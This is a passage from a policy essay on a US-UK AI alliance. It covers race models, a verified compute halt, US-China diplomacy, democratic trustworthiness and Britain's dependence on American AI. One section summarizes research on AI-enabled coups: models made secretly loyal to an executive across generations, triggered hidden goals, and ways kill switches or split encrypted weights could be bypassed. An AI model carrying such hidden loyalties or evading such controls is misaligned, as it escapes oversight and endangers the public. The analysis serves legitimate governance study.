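| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, extra teams raise the risk of catastrophe, except that they lower it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. More surprisingly, the risk also rises when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak will take more risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close will drop precautions to stay ahead. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader's safety is Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is the gap between the leader and the runner-up.

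That expression includes both sides of the argument about an entente: a bigger gap lets the leader be more careful, as Aschenbrenner hopes, and more enmity makes it less careful, as Tegmark fears. Armstrong and colleagues recommend both merging teams and building trust between them, but an alliance against a third party may achieve the merger and reduce the trust. If three teams know one another's capabilities, μ is 2 and enmity is 0.5, the formulas give a 32% chance of disaster. If two of the teams merge and nothing else changes, the chance falls to 23%. If the merger alarms the third team enough to raise enmity to 1, the chance rises to 42%. The merger increases the overall risk if it pushes enmity above about 0.72.

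The model leaves out a good deal, since each team sets its safety level once and cannot watch its rivals or bargain with them. It also assumes that any team could achieve total safety by accepting a delay, which Tegmark denies.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models rivals that respond to each other. Two firms continuously choose how fast to advance while knowledge about safety grows at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low enough, racing is an equilibrium but lasting joint restraint is not. At intermediate levels of risk, both can be stable, and at high levels only restraint can, even without a treaty or regulator. Fudenberg and Koh describe the players as companies but think the results might also apply to the United States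 and China.

In their model, secrecy is the problem because a firm that can hide its progress may build up a large lead before the other responds. The apparent contradiction with Armstrong and colleagues arises because the two models give the players different options. News that a rival is close does harm when the only possible response is to cut corners, but it can help when the other side can also stop. The result also gives some support to Tegmark's hope that countries will restrain themselves out of self-interest, provided their leaders believe the danger is large.

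Experiments on people offer a little evidence about who takes the risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between Safe and Unsafe development in a game that lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. As the title indicates, players who fell behind tended to make unsafe choices. A short game is weak evidence about how governments behave, but the finding suggests a risk in the entente strategy, which aims to put the other side behind and keep it there.

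### A worked example

Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that the United States is nine months ahead of China and would use the whole lead for safety work. Pooling researchers and chips with its allies adds two months. China responds with more money and fewer precautions, which shortens the lead by four. The coalition is left with 9 + 2 − 4 = 7 months, two fewer than the United States would have had alone.

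| Months China gains by responding | Lead left for safety work | Compared with no alliance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 2 more |
| 1 | 10 | 1 more |
| 2 | 9 | no change |
| 4 | 7 | 2 fewer |
| 6 | 5 | 4 fewer |

The alliance stops helping when China's response cancels the two months gained from pooling, however long the original lead was.

However, only the part of China's response that the alliance causes should count. If China would have gained three of the four months anyway, the United States alone would have had six months, and the alliance's seven would be an improvement. Allies may also get more done in each month. Seven months of pooled safety research would achieve as much as nine months of American research if it were about 29% more productive. But a rival that speeds up by dropping precautions is more likely to cause a disaster itself, and the table does not include this risk.

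Nobody can say with much confidence how strongly China would respond. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), by the same pair and Matthew Rendall, concludes that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If so, an alliance could do a lot to provoke it. But Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) describes China as already determined to catch up, with a leader who has pushed for a self-sufficient AI industry. That push is partly a response to American export controls, so it is hard to tell how much China would have done without them.

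Besides speeding up its own AI work, a rival could respond in ways that make nuclear war more likely. Rendall and colleagues worry that a race would encourage nuclear states to automate decisions about launching weapons. They also worry that it would make the balance of power hard to judge, because nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles. Aschenbrenner suggested that superintelligence might find submarines and stop missiles. If Chinese leaders believed him, they would have a reason to act before it could do so. Rendall and colleagues note that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat such schemes. Even so, a government that fears a disarming strike may be quicker to fire in a crisis.

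### A verified halt

The main alternative to a lead is an agreement under which the United States and China both stop. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a full draft of one in 2025. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much compute as the draft would allow. People could still use existing models.

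Verification relies on frontier training needing thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Governments would gather the chips into monitored sites and track new ones from the factory. Inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. The United States and China would lead an executive council, and each could also gather its own evidence about the other.

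Members would enforce the agreement by refusing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out, and by using sanctions and visa bans. If a country still pursued superintelligence, members would disrupt its programme, and as a last resort might use sabotage or force. Scher and colleagues want almost every country to join, because they think a halt by the United States and China alone would last only a couple of years before someone else caught up. They admit that their plan would give up the American lead, expose some secrets to inspectors and delay useful technology, and that the political will for it does not exist.

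Research would be the hardest thing to verify, because a few researchers with a new idea are much harder to find than a building full of chips. Better methods allow developers to train a more capable model with the same compute, so a fixed limit on compute becomes looser every year. The draft therefore also bans research that would advance AI towards superintelligence, and would use interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance.

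Gan identifies another weakness, which is that if countries keep accumulating chips during a pause, a country that starts cheating later can progress faster. In his example, a follower that cheated at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, but one that started two years later would need only 5.74 months. After 18.9 months, the catch-up time drops below 6.89 months, and the monitoring needed to deter cheating then costs more than the agreement is worth to the parties. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement would fail from the start. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause, far longer than any of these periods. Gan's dates depend on assumed costs and benefits, but they suggest that a treaty should restrict the supply of new chips as well as their use.

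Safety research that both countries carry out and verify would extend the agreement in the same example to 25.5 months. Rivals could share some kinds of safety research more easily than others. Methods for counting chips and checking what a data centre is doing are among the easier ones, because both sides need them and they add nothing to a model's abilities. Sharing techniques that make a model follow its developer's intentions is riskier, because they may also make it a better product or a more reliable weapon, and sharing findings about how to break a model's safeguards is riskier still.

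Rivals can nevertheless sometimes share sensitive findings about software. Thorbecke's *AI armageddon looks different from China* describes how Calif, a Californian security company, used AI tools to develop an attack that could take over an account on WeChat, an app that much of daily life in China depends on. Calif told WeChat's owner, Tencent, which quickly fixed the problem. Tencent had good reason to want that information, so the case is weak evidence about whether governments would share findings about their own best models.

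### What Washington and Beijing will accept

The United States has ruled out a global regulator. President Trump called global AI rules a "globalist scheme" in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2026. The next day, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States supported international dialogue but not global governance, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address* reported that more than 20 national leaders had just called for binding safety measures, and that neither the United States nor China had signed the call.

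Trump has been more willing to deal with China directly. Later that week he and President Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and hold AI talks in November. Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it led China by at least a year (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, CBS News). After the two met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. Neither announcement limits how fast or how far companies may develop AI.

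China's government is friendlier to international institutions. In November 2025 Xi promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation to set rules, which Chinese officials said could be based in Shanghai (*China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*, Dawn). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to oversight within a UN framework. But according to Mint, the people who build and regulate China's leading models do not intend to slow down while American companies are ahead.

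The clearest Chinese warning about superintelligence appeared in November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. The essay warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But the essay did not call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view. Some Chinese developers are openly moving in the opposite direction from the warning. Zhipu, for example, wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

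A few days later, Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). This is better evidence of policy than the essay because it comes from Xi himself. It commits China to very little, but the two leaders now describe part of the problem in similar terms.

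### Whether an alliance helps or hinders a deal

Chinese officials and state media already treat Western coordination on AI safety as a way of holding China back. In September 2026 Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", meaning developers should slow down so safety research can catch up, and the heads of several rival companies supported him. *China Daily* compared the idea to a club that had written its membership rules before announcing the guest list. *Global Times* called Anthropic's proposal a "Cold War playbook" (*How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, CNA). State media have an interest in saying this, but their suspicion has some basis, since Amodei's strategy is to isolate adversaries until they accept the coalition's terms.

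At a summit in June 2026, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg presented partnerships among free-market economies as the alternative to global governance (*US rejects global AI governance*, IANS, 2026). The measures that allies take to stay ahead can also strain negotiations. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, CNA). China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

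The case that an alliance could help a deal is stronger than this record suggests. Any verified halt would need to track new chips through the supply chain, much of which the allies control. The allies could also bring in third countries that would otherwise catch up while the United States and China paused. A capability gap even makes cheating easier to deter. Gan calculates that a follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and that deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

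A lead over China makes an agreement easier to police but harder to reach, because neither China, while behind, nor Trump, while ahead, wants to stop. In the pattern of restraint that Fudenberg and Koh describe, the follower keeps racing until it draws level, and only then do both sides pause. An alliance that meant to stay ahead would therefore have to offer China something worth more than catching up, such as access to chips under inspection or a share in the benefits. Aschenbrenner would make such an offer only when victory was certain, by which time China might have spent years racing and the dangerous systems might already exist.

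The effect of an alliance therefore depends on what the allies do together. Denying China chips lengthens the lead but gives China more reason to race. Britain and the United States could test models and develop verification methods together without provoking much of a response from China, and an agreement with China would need both. They would also lose little by showing China the verification methods before any negotiation began, and doing so would make the alliance look less exclusive.

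## Whether democracies can be trusted with the advantage

Amodei and Aschenbrenner would prefer that democracies, rather than authoritarian states, have the most powerful AI. That preference rests on three claims: democracies treat their own citizens better, they treat other countries better, and they would remain democracies after gaining so much power. Political scientists have good evidence that democracies treat their own citizens better, but mixed evidence about how they treat other countries. No one can yet have direct evidence of how an elected government would behave with AI far more capable than today's.

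### Elections and restraints

The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, which scores countries using the judgements of thousands of experts, distinguishes electoral democracies from liberal ones. An electoral democracy has free and fair elections, votes for all adults, and enough freedom of speech and association for opponents to compete. A liberal democracy also protects everyone's civil liberties equally and has courts and a legislature that can restrain the government. The argument for trusting democracies with AI depends mostly on those restraints, because a leader who won a fair election could still use AI to avoid losing later ones.

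According to *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the United States is no longer a liberal democracy, for the first time in over 50 years. Its score on the report's index, which runs from 0 to 1, fell by 24% in 2025 to 0.57, and its rank dropped from 20th to 51st of 179 countries. The score for Congress's ability to restrain the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61, while the score for the courts fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. The elections score held up because it reflects the free and fair vote of 2024. These scores are expert opinions, and the administration's supporters would dispute many of them, but some of the events behind them are matters of record. Nord and colleagues cite the administration's refusal to follow court orders and its dismissal of inspectors general at 17 or more agencies. They also add Britain to their list of 44 countries that are becoming less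 democratic.

### How democracies treat their own citizens

Davenport, a political scientist who studied 137 countries from 1976 to 1996, found that democracy reduces state repression, especially where many people vote and parties compete. It reduces abuses such as torture and killing more than it reduces restrictions on civil liberties. This is a reason for concern about AI, because mass surveillance is closer to a restriction on civil liberties than to torture or killing. Davenport also found that serious political conflict can outweigh democracy's effect.

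Scholars are less sure why democracies repress less. *Democracy and State Repression*, a thesis that Davenport supervised, calls the evidence for the pattern overwhelming but argues that nobody has properly tested the explanations. Courts and voters may hold governments back, or people who can vote may have less reason to riot, which gives their governments less occasion for violence. Political Violence at a Glance's *Does Democracy Constrain Rulers or Pacify Dissidents?* (2015) reported preliminary evidence from Africa for the second explanation. Democratic governments there were no less likely than others to kill dissidents when faced with the same kind of riot or strike. If that held elsewhere, a democratic government that felt threatened and had AI tools of repression might be less restrained than its record in calmer periods suggests.

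Even so, anyone choosing which government to live under has good reason to choose a democracy. But this evidence cannot show that a democratic lead in AI would help people under other governments. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei accepts that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-powered repression by the Chinese Communist Party. An American lead would not stop that repression unless the coalition used its power to intervene.

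### How democracies treat other countries

Democracies rarely fight one another, a pattern known as the democratic peace. Imai and Lo (2021), in *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, calculated that an overlooked cause could explain this pattern away only if it were 47 times as common among pairs of democracies as among other pairs of countries. By their measure, the link between democracy and peace is at least five times as robust as the link between smoking and lung cancer. This is strong evidence that Britain need not fear an American attack. It gives much less reassurance to China and other countries that are not democracies, because the finding is about peace between democracies.

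Once at war, democracies do not seem to treat foreign civilians better than other states do. Downes (2007), in *Restraint or Propellant?*, examined wars between states from 1900 to 2003 and found democracies significantly more likely than other states to kill more than 50,000 noncombatants. Downes found no improvement in more recent wars. *Covenants Without the Sword* (2006), by Valentino, Huth and Croco, covers the same period but finds no evidence that a state's form of government explains whether it targets civilians.

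*Bear Any Burden?* (Valentino, Huth and Croco, 2010), by the same three authors, did find that highly democratic states lose significantly fewer of their own soldiers and civilians in war. It argued that leaders who answer to voters try hard to keep those losses down. AI could weaken this restraint on war, because a government that can send drones instead of soldiers risks fewer of its voters' lives and so has less to explain to them afterwards.

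Covert action escapes voters' attention almost entirely. In *Covert Regime Change*, the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke counted 64 secret American attempts to overthrow foreign governments during the Cold War, ten times the number of open ones. According to *Rule by Secrecy* (2026), a review of the book, the United States supported authoritarian forces in 44 of the 64, and at least six of the operations sought to replace liberal democracies with authoritarian regimes. Such operations would not count against the democratic peace unless they became wars. This record matters to the entente strategy because Amodei wants democracies' intelligence services to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside".

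*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a reply to Amodei in Current Affairs, argues that he asks the wrong question. It considers a government's treatment of its own people an internal matter and argues that other countries should worry about whether that government is aggressive. By that standard, it judges the United States to be much the greater threat. Its examples include the Vietnam War, the wars after September 2001, the seizure of Venezuela's president, and threats to take Greenland by force. Greenland belongs to Denmark, an American ally and one of the three highest-scoring countries on V-Dem's index.

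The magazine is right that "autocratic" and "aggressive" are different things, and that Amodei moves too quickly from one to the other. Its conclusion that China is more trustworthy is harder to accept. China has fought fewer wars in recent decades, but it has also had less power to fight far from home, and a decisive lead in AI would change that. Its restraint as a weaker state is poor evidence of how it would behave as the strongest, and it already claims Taiwan. Much of the article's case also concerns the people now running the American government, who will leave office. That weakens the case, but it is little reassurance about America, since unknown successors will inherit any advantage they build.

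On this evidence, a fellow democracy has more reason than anyone else to prefer an American lead to a Chinese one.

### How AI could help someone seize power

Claims about how democracies behave are of little use if the country leading in AI stops being a democracy. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over an established democracy. It considers systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and identifies three ways such systems would make a coup easier.

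One risk is open loyalty to a leader. In mature democracies, soldiers and officials usually refuse to join a coup, but a head of state who replaced them with obedient AI systems, like the robotic police Aschenbrenner worries about, would not need their consent. A second risk is secret loyalty. The chief executive of an AI company could instruct its systems to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to the executive. Those models would do the same to their successors, until armed forces were using systems that obeyed the executive. The third risk is exclusive access. A few executives or officials might keep the best models to themselves and use them to plan a takeover that nobody else could detect.

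Nobody has tried any of this, and the argument assumes systems much more capable than those of April 2025, when the paper appeared. Researchers have built models that hide a goal until a trigger appears, so simple forms of secret loyalty are technically possible. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a later forum post, argues that fewer people will be needed to cause political disruption once hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos spread to other developers and to open models, but such disruption would still fall far short of replacing a government.

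Amodei shares much of this concern. He ranks the actors he fears in order: the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are competitive in AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and finally AI companies. Davidson and colleagues, by contrast, put leaders of AI projects among the most likely plotters and consider them the greatest risk for secret loyalties. Amodei runs an AI company, which he admits makes the subject awkward, and readers may want to discount his ranking a little. He ranks companies last because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, but that is less reassuring if they supply the state's weapons.

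Amodei's rule for democracies is to use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. For autonomous weapons, his main fear is that too few people will have their "fingers on the button". In his later essay, he suggests giving courts or a legal review panel an off switch for such weapons, and giving anyone facing government action the right to use AI as capable as the government's. These safeguards are sensible, but a government has to adopt them before it has a reason to oppose them.

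This danger is also an argument against Aschenbrenner's plan to merge the leading American laboratories. Davidson and colleagues point out that a single project far ahead of everyone else is the best place to stage a coup. No outsider would have the skill to check its models for hidden loyalties, and the armed forces would depend on one supplier. Because the project's country might dominate all others, a successful coup there could extend to the rest of the world. They accept that merging projects could reduce other risks, but would support a merger only if those risks required it. They would want any merged project to be overseen by legislators, courts and ideally allied nations.

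### Whether allies can check one another

The most promising answer to these doubts is that allies would restrain each other. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives two reasons in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) why a coalition is less likely than a single democracy to turn authoritarian. First, each member fears being overpowered by the others, so each will demand checks. Second, few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so the typical leader in a group is safer than one leader picked at random.

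A simple calculation shows how much the second reason could matter. Suppose each of five leaders has a 10% chance of being a would-be autocrat, independently of the others. A country acting alone runs a 10% risk, while the chance that at least three of the five are would-be autocrats, and so form a majority, is about 0.9%. But leaders are not independent when the same political movements spread across borders, as V-Dem's list of 44 countries suggests they do. The calculation also assumes equal votes. Forethought's proposal would give the United States 52% of the votes, so for ordinary decisions the risk would again depend on the American leader alone.

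There is some evidence that outside pressure restrains governments. *Third Party Actors and the Intentional Targeting of Civilians in War* (Appel and Prorok, 2019) examined 104 conflicts between states from 1900 to 2003. Governments targeted civilians less when they had strong alliances and trade with countries that had signed the relevant treaties, and so could expect to be penalised for abuses. A country whose allies need it more than it needs them can expect lighter penalties. Allies can also take part in abuses, as Britain did when it helped the United States overthrow Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh, in 1953.

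To restrain an American government, Britain would need some power that did not depend on American goodwill. A veto is the most obvious, but it binds only a government that keeps its agreements, and one prepared to defy its own judges may ignore a British objection. Davidson and colleagues mention the wartime Quebec Agreement as a model for sharing decisions. Under it, a joint committee of Americans, Britons and Canadians managed the development of nuclear weapons, but the collaboration broke down soon after the war.

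Inspection rights would be more useful, because Britain cannot object to what it does not know about. British inspectors would need records of who was using the joint systems and for what, and enough access to test the models for hidden loyalties. AISI has the staff to attempt this, but it would need models of its own nearly as capable as those it was testing, and it could get them only from American companies.

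Allies would have an even stronger check if they controlled something the United States needs. Forethought suggests that they could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, close their markets to American AI, or forbid their citizens to work on American projects. The Netherlands and Japan could threaten to withhold equipment. Britain could threaten to bar its researchers from American projects, though many of them might move. Forethought also proposes that the leaders of all the founding members hold kill switches for the project's data centres, and that each member keep part of the encrypted model weights so that no country could unlock them alone. These are the most serious checks anyone has suggested, but half of the data centres would be in the United States. Engineers there might disconnect a switch or copy the weights while a model was running, and Forethought proposes the encryption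 only "if technically feasible".

Britain could always leave to avoid taking part in abuses, and its departure would embarrass Washington, but the United States would keep whatever the partners had already built. The threat to leave is therefore strongest at the beginning, when the project still needs British work, and weakens as the project succeeds.

### A partner that ignores its courts

Suppose that by 2029 Britain and the United States have jointly built an AI system that finds hostile hackers by searching communications data. It runs in both countries. An American newspaper reveals that officials have used it to identify government employees who talk to journalists. A federal court orders them to stop. The administration appeals and loses in the Supreme Court, but keeps using the system this way.

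British ministers would struggle to say when the administration had crossed the line. During the appeal, it could present its conduct as an ordinary legal dispute. After the final judgment, it might claim to have complied, and only someone with access to the system's records could contradict it. Without that access, Britain would have to rely on press reports.

Ministers could then stop sending British data and recall British staff, but the American copy would keep working, perhaps a little less well. If Britain had a kill switch, using it would shut down a system that also protected American hospitals and banks, and probably British ones, from foreign attack. Few prime ministers would do that to an ally over American domestic law, especially if Washington could retaliate, so the switch might go unused in the kind of case it was meant for.

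An agreement could instead be designed so that a government that broke the rules would lose use of the system if its partner did nothing. For example, the system might need new keys from both governments every 90 days, and each could withhold its keys if the other had disobeyed a final judgment of its own highest court. If the US government did so, Britain would only have to decline to renew. The system's defensive functions could run on separate keys that stayed valid. A government could still try to build a way around this, but it would need time and the help of engineers, some of whom might refuse or reveal the attempt.

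The same clause would work less well against Britain. British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, so a prime minister with a large majority could change the law instead of defying a judge. A fair agreement would need to forbid specific uses, such as spying on political opponents, as well as require obedience to courts. Even then, the United States would find the agreement easier to enforce than Britain would, because it could cut off Britain's access to American models.

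### The countries left outside

Most of the world's people would have no part in these arrangements, although a war or an escaped AI system would affect them too. Nord and colleagues calculate that 74% of people live in autocracies and 7% in liberal democracies. Few people in autocracies can hold their own rulers to account, and a coalition of democracies would give them no say over its decisions either.

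Forethought itself calls its proposed group of nine founding countries "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as perhaps the only feasible alternative to one country making all the decisions. Countries outside the group would be "in good standing" if they agreed not to train frontier models without permission and did not attack members. They could then buy access to some of the project's models, trade in AI products and receive a share of its profits. Members would promise not to use AI to violate the sovereignty of countries in good standing. Countries that refused these terms would lose all AI-related trade.

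For a poor country with no hope of building a frontier model, this may be a better offer than it would get from a purely American project. The sums are uncertain. Forethought reserves 10% of the equity for countries in good standing and divides half of that equally among them. If 180 countries qualified, each would get about 0.03% from the equal half, plus an amount based on its population. The promise about sovereignty is more valuable than the equity, but it is also weaker because the members would decide whether they had kept it.

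Amodei likewise wants the disadvantages of staying outside his coalition to be clear. A country's consent means little when refusing would leave it so much worse off. His defenders can answer that no country consented to the present situation either, in which a few American and Chinese companies impose risks on everyone. That is a good reason to prefer a coalition that shares its benefits, but it does not explain why outsiders should have no say about risks to their own populations. Members could at least promise to warn outsiders of dangerous incidents and let an independent body hear their complaints.

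### Who belongs, and for how long

Earlier plans for clubs of democracies mostly avoided the question of who qualifies by starting from a list of countries. In 2020 Boris Johnson's government suggested a group of ten, the G7 countries plus Australia, India and South Korea, mainly to develop alternatives to Chinese suppliers of 5G equipment. It never became a formal body, though Britain invited the three extra countries to the G7 summit it hosted in 2021. Also in 2020, Jared Cohen and Richard Fontaine proposed a "T-12" of "techno-democracies" in the magazine *Foreign Affairs*. Their list also included India, as well as Israel, Finland and Sweden.

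Nord and colleagues now count India, the world's most populous country, as an autocracy. A strict test would therefore exclude it, though both plans wanted it as a counterweight to China. A test of liberal democracy would also exclude the United States, without which the coalition would not be worth joining. Governments are therefore unlikely to let an outside index decide who qualifies. If the members decide for themselves, they will be tempted to call a useful partner a democracy whatever its courts are like.

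Judging members' conduct, as Amodei's rule against AI-powered repression does, would be more practical than judging whole political systems. Inspectors can check whether police use autonomous weapons more easily than they can decide whether a country is democratic. Forethought's draft treaty sets no democratic test at all and invites China to join, though not as a founder. Such a coalition might be safer for the world, but its supporters could no longer defend it by arguing that democracies deserve the lead.

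Removing a member is harder than admitting one. Forethought's draft lets members vote to keep an applicant out but has no procedure for expelling a member, and the United States would have enough votes to block any decision that needed a two-thirds majority. The European Union has had a similar problem. It can suspend a member's voting rights only if all the other members agree that the country has seriously and persistently breached the union's values, and for years Poland and Hungary protected each other.

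Polish voters replaced their government in 2023, and Nord and colleagues now list Poland and Brazil among ten countries that are recovering. Such recoveries are a reason to suspend a failing member before expelling it, for instance by withholding new models and data until its government obeys the courts again. Expulsion would also free the country from inspection while leaving it with everything it had learned. Suspending the United States, however, would work only if the other members could manage without American models and chips for a while, which they cannot do now.

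## Britain's dependence and American bargaining power

Britain buys most of its advanced AI from American companies, which gives Washington a possible means of pressure when the two governments disagree. The best test of this so far is the Technology Prosperity Deal, which they signed in September 2025. The United States suspended the deal three months later in a dispute over tax, food and online safety, but won few concessions by doing so. British ministers seem to have responded more to a threatened tariff on British goods.

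### Dependence and leverage

A country depends on another for something if losing the supply would hurt and finding a replacement would take a long time. Interdependent countries rely on each other, though seldom equally. Leverage is the ability to win concessions by threatening to break off the exchange, and it belongs to the side that would lose less. The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye developed this idea in *Power and Interdependence* (1977), which separates the immediate harm of a disruption from the harm that remains once a country has adapted. The lasting harm matters more in bargaining, because a country that can change suppliers within a month need not concede much to avoid a month of disruption.

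Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) explains how a state can gain leverage over almost everyone at once. In networks such as finance and the internet, new users tend to join the hubs that already have the most users, so a few hubs carry most of the traffic. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut an opponent off (the "chokepoint effect"). One of the paper's main examples is SWIFT, the Belgium-based messaging service that banks use to arrange international payments. After the September 11 attacks, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

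To use a hub on its territory as leverage, a state needs laws and agencies that can give the hub orders. The United States has shown that it can put heavy pressure on its AI companies. In February 2026 it designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump told federal departments to stop using the company's models. Anthropic sued, and Piper (2026) notes in *Tech and the special relationship* that some legal scholars doubted the ban would survive in court. But a company that could lose its government's business has reason to comply before any judge rules. Piper expects most American technology companies to side with Washington if Britain falls out of favour.

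Using a chokepoint also has a cost. Other countries notice, and start looking for ways round it.

### What Britain buys from America

According to Just Security's *Trading Sovereignty for Scale?*, the United States and China together have more than 90% of the world's AI supercomputers, with the United States well ahead. British organisations can rent compute abroad, but they are unlikely to rent it from China for sensitive work, so in practice they rely on American suppliers.

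Britain also depends on American companies for ordinary cloud computing. The Competition and Markets Authority, Britain's competition regulator, found in 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each received 30–40% of British customers' spending on cloud services. Government departments also find it hard to leave a supplier once they have built systems around it. Piper reports that in December 2025 the Ministry of Defence gave the American software company Palantir a £240 million contract without competition, partly because it needed a product compatible with its existing systems.

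American companies also provide a large share of the investment in Britain's digital infrastructure. Official statistics put the total at £11.2 billion in 2025, down 4% from 2024, according to *UK digital infrastructure just tripled on paper, not on site* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft alone has earmarked about £11 billion for British cloud and AI infrastructure over four years. That averages about £2.75 billion a year, about a quarter of the 2025 total, although the two figures may not cover quite the same things.

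Washington could act fastest on access to models, as it did in the September 2026 dispute over AISI. Cloud services in British data centres might last a little longer. Chips already in Britain would work for years, but Britain could not easily replace them.

### What the deal says

The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal*, signed at Chequers on 18 September 2025, covers AI, civil nuclear power, fusion and quantum technology. On AI, the two governments "intend" to run joint research programmes, build scientific models and datasets for fields such as cancer treatment and fusion, and give researchers access to public compute in both countries. They also plan to promote "pro-innovation" policy and exports of American and British chips, data centres and models. AISI and CAISI would work on standards and measurement, study the most advanced models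 and exchange staff. The memorandum does not mention loss of control or any limit on AI development.

The Technology Prosperity Deal creates no legal obligations and commits neither government to spend anything. Either government can leave by giving written notice, which takes effect after 180 days unless the two agree on a different date. Lentini and Adam (2025), in *The US-UK Technology Prosperity Deal*, a generally favourable analysis for the business group BritishAmerican Business, complain that the commitments lack targets and timelines. They point out that the two countries' main research funding agencies had already signed a memorandum in 2023. They also describe the deal as including a commitment to develop frontier models together, but the commitment in the text covers only scientific models.

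The clause that proved most important, near the end, provides that the memorandum "becomes operative alongside substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, a trade agreement of May 2025. That agreement left a 10% American tariff on most British goods but reduced planned tariffs on cars and aircraft parts. Making progress on one matter depend on concessions in another is called issue linkage. The memorandum does not define "substantive progress" or specify who decides whether it has happened, so either government can declare that there has not been enough.

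The clause also affects the deal's timetable. Ministers were to form a working group within six months of the memorandum taking effect. Lentini and Adam counted from the signing and expected a meeting by mid-March 2026. On a literal reading, however, the six months would not start until Washington was satisfied about trade.

### Suspension and partial revival

The United States suspended the deal in December 2025, weeks after the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, kept Britain's digital services tax in her Budget. Kirkwood (2026) explains in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* that the tax takes 2% of what search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. It applies only to companies, mostly American, with revenues above £500 million worldwide and £25 million from British users. It raises about £800 million a year, according to City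 AM's *US puts UK tech deal on ice after Budget digital tax move*. When the two countries made their trade deal in May, Washington had called the tax "discriminatory" and asked Britain to remove it promptly, in a USTR fact sheet titled *U.S.-UK Reach Historic Trade Deal*.

American officials also objected to Britain's food standards and to the Online Safety Act, under which the regulator Ofcom polices harmful content on internet platforms. ARY News' *US pauses implementation of $40 billion technology deal with Britain* (2025) reports that British ministers refused to negotiate away either the tax or the digital rules. China Daily's *US suspends implementation of tech deal with Britain* (2025) reports that the American side cited the section of the memorandum that contains the trade clause when it announced the pause. A British official told the press this was "hardball negotiating".

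In February 2026 the two governments tentatively resumed talks on civil nuclear technology and a joint summit on fusion, according to a Financial Times report carried by CNA. Piper reported that AI and quantum technology were still on hold in March. The tax dispute then got worse. In June Trump threatened a 100% tariff on any country that imposed such a tax on American technology companies (Ingham (2026), *Trump threatens 100% tariff on countries that tax US tech giants*). His administration later said this was "not a bluff", and in August Andy Burnham's government signalled that it was willing to reconsider the tax (Ventura (2026), *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*). According to Kirkwood, ministers meant to replace the tax once a global solution was in place, rather than scrap it immediately.

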